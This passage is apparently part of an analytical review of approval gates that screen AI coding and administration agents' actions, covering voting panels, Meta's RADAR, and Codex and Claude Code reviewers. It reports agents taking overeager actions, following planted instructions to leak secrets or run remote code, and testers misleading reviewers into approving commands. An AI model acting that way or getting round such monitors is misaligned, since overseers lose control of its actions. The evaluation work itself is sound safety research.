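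The stress test may be too optimistic for correlations between 0 and 1, because its Gaussian copula rarely makes a whole panel fail together unless the correlation is very high. A false report that every validator reads can make them all fail together much more often, even when the correlation between pairs is the same.

### How reliable the 0.3 per cent is

He and Yu give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0 to 0.8 per cent for the full gate's rate of unsafe approvals. But five runs of the same scenario are not independent, and the two approvals came from at most two of the 120 unsafe scenarios. If they came from two, as many as about 6 per cent of such scenarios could sometimes get past the gate.

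The figures for the static policy are also hard to explain. Fixed rules return the same verdict on a scenario in all five runs, so the number of unsafe approvals should be a multiple of five. The reported 34.7 per cent corresponds to 208 approvals, whereas 205 would be 34.2 per cent and 210 would be 35.0 per cent. The confidence interval, 30.5 to 38.9 per cent, is about as wide as one from 600 independent trials, but with 120 scenarios and fixed verdicts it should normally be about twice as wide. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap between the rules and the full gate, but the published intervals may overstate the precision of the results.

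A larger concern is that the same two people wrote the scenarios, the labels, the static policy's rules and the validators' roles. The calibration and test scenarios also came from the same collection of templates, and the paper does not mention holding back whole types of change for the final test. The result therefore shows that the gate can catch dangers its designers had in mind, but it is much weaker evidence about dangers they had not considered.

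He and Yu modeled human review only as a delay, which they assumed had a median of 12 minutes and exceeded 45 minutes in 5% of cases. They did not ask anyone to review the changes, so the test cannot show whether the gate makes fewer mistakes than an experienced administrator.

Nobody else appears to have repeated the evaluation. He and Yu say they plan to release the scenarios, prompts, rules and prototype code. The code for *OpenKedge*, their earlier protocol, is public, but its description does not mention the voting gate.

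Xu, Ounis and colleagues praise the evaluation for measuring prevented harm and adopt its design as their standard, but they tested their own protocol rather than this one. Their protocol certifies that agents agree on their reasoning as well as their verdict. It reached a certified decision on the same tasks as a signed majority vote, and they proved that it could not cover more tasks with the same guarantees. A plain majority vote is therefore a useful baseline for any complicated rule. He and Yu did not report how their mixed panel would have done with a majority vote.

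### A court of five models

Another test, by the designer of the 24-run pilot that compared checks with and without memory, covered a gate with five model roles. One model proposes an action and two opponents challenge it. A judge weighs the arguments without knowing which model made them, and an auditor checks whether the others followed the procedure. A small conventional program makes the final decision and can issue a single-use permission for one exact action. The models cannot issue that permission, even if all five agree.

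The strict version requires an opponent model from a different company and refuses the action if none is available. A weaker version uses another model from the same company and records the substitution. One test run used Grok as the outside opponent, and a later high-risk case used Gemini and a model specialised in defensive security. In one high-risk run, the auditor found the procedure valid, but the program refused permission because objections about the evidence remained unresolved.

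These runs show that the parts can work together and that following the procedure correctly does not guarantee approval. The designer reported no error rates, so the runs do not show how often the court is right. The court could authorise only writes to a sandbox.

### Gates in daily use

The largest deployment with published figures is at Meta, where a gate called RADAR decides which code changes can be merged without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that a typical AI-written change must pass eligibility rules, simple static checks, a risk score, a language model's review and a final round of deterministic checks. The model must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher and place every part of the change in a safe category, such as removing unused code. A single sign of risk disqualifies the change.

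The gate also uses past results. Meta's coding agent works from reusable sets of instructions, and each set needs a 60-day record with no production incidents before its changes can skip human review. Each set also has a daily limit on changes. Sets with a good record can submit changes from the safest half by risk score, while others are limited to the safest fifth.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and accepted more than 331,000. Engineers reversed the accepted changes a third as often as other changes, and the accepted changes caused production incidents one-fiftieth as often. Much of this difference may come from selection, because the gate accepts only changes that a model trained to predict incidents rates as low risk. The figures show that a layered gate can handle this volume, but not that it reviews the same change better than a person would.

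*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A sandbox contains most actions, and a second model reviews requests to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company, 720 needed review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

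On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3 per cent of overeager actions. It also denied 99.3 per cent of actions prompted by planted instructions to run remote code, reveal secrets or upload data. That rate fell to 90.2 per cent when deletion and data tampering were included, though Trębacz and colleagues considered many of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. Their testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

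Yang and colleagues' independent test of Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code had much less favourable results. None of the three blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Stating the limits in each request had made the reviewers more accurate, and it also changed what the agents did. They proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs when the researchers repeated the tasks with the limits included.

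Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions that used its model reviewer with sessions in which people approved each action. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, 2.4 per cent of those with the model reviewer and 6.3 per cent of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of the gap. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic dangerous actions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the improvement was on attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

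These deployments provide evidence about layered checks and single reviewers, but little about voting. The best evidence on n-of-m panels that judge agents' actions still comes from a prototype tested on invented scenarios.

### Delay and cost

The full gate in He and Yu's test used more validators for riskier actions. The table includes the ambiguous scenarios.

| Risk tier | Validators | Scenarios | Median delay | Tokens per check |
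|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 164 | 1.45 s | 8,100 |
| Medium | 4 | 147 | 2.36 s | 32,400 |
| High | 7 | 89 | 4.12 s | 82,700 |

A low-risk check cost about half a cent and a high-risk one 8 cents. Providers charge by the number of tokens, or short pieces of text, that a model reads and writes. The high-risk check used ten times as many tokens because it had more validators and each one processed about three times as much text.

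The delay runs from the agent's proposal to the finished proof, so it excludes the gate's final verification and any second attempt after a rejection. Each model call could take up to 20 seconds, and the software allowed two retries after malformed output, so a single validator could delay a decision by about a minute.

A delay of a few seconds matters little for the slow administrative changes that He and Yu consider, which people make rarely and plan in advance, but it would be far too long for routing network traffic or checking every request to a website.

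Coding agents fall between these cases, because most of their actions are harmless but a few can do serious damage. Sending all 10,000 actions in OpenAI's sample to a panel of seven would add 11.4 hours of waiting and cost $800, while sending only the 720 actions outside the sandbox would add 49 minutes and cost $58.

For high-stakes changes, token costs are unlikely to determine whether the panel is worth using. Suppose one in 1,000 changes is unsafe. Checking 1,000 changes would cost $80 and, at the error rates in the test, stop 0.18 more unsafe changes on average than self-review would. The panel would pay for itself if an unsafe change cost more than about $440. If its real advantage were only a tenth as large, the break-even point would be about $4,400, still far less than the cost of losing a production database.

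### What wrongful rejections do to users

Wrongful rejections can take more time to resolve than the checks take to run. At a rate of 3.1 per cent, the full gate would wrongly reject 31 of 1,000 safe changes. If an administrator needed ten minutes to resolve each one, resolving them all would take about five hours.

Wrongful rejections also add up within a task. If mistakes are independent, a task with 20 safe changes has a 47 per cent chance of at least one wrongful rejection at that rate. At the 0.4 per cent rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code, the chance is 8 per cent.

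In ordinary use, most of the full gate's rejections would probably be wrong. In the test, 94 per cent were correct because about a third of the trials involved unsafe changes. If only 1 per cent of 10,000 proposed changes were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, the gate would correctly reject about 100 changes and wrongly reject 307. Three out of four rejections would then be false alarms, and reviewers might start to approve rejected changes without looking closely.

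In tests of *AgentTrust* on an independent benchmark, adding a model reviewer to the rules cut missed dangers from 6.4 to 0.3 per cent but raised wrongful blocks from 2.1 to 4.8 per cent. The model flagged routine work, such as copying files to a staging server, because it had no information about the project's policies. In a pilot on another benchmark, the software used the model only for actions the rules had already marked as doubtful. This kept about 80 per cent of the reduction in missed dangers, with only about 30 per cent of the increase in wrongful blocks.

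A rejection does less harm if the agent can recover from it. Trębacz and colleagues have their reviewer explain each denial, and Codex then finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. In an experiment by Zhu and colleagues, agents received an accurate account of the current state after a refusal and chose a safe next step in all 257 responses. The prototype by He and Yu, by contrast, returns an error to the agent and logs the failure for administrators.

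With the *NOMOS* rules in place, the airline agent solved more tasks even though it made only about a third as many changes to bookings. The rules refused 228 calls, and the separate hand-written rules would have refused all of them. For the retailer, the two sets of rules agreed on 153 of 159 refusals.

Users may also switch the gate off to avoid interruptions. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks disabled. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command that began with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. Similarly, when OpenAI trained a model to review code, it accepted somewhat more missed problems so that the model would raise fewer false alarms.

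How strict a gate should be depends on what the agent can damage. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who lets the model reviewer handle ordinary coding but checks every call by hand when an agent works on production systems. For everyday work, a slightly weaker gate that people keep switched on can be safer than a strict one they avoid. If one user in ten disabled a gate that approves 0.3 per cent of unsafe actions, about 10 per cent of all unsafe actions would go through, assuming these users' agents were as error-prone as everyone else's. A gate that everyone used would let through about half as many, even if it missed 5 per cent.
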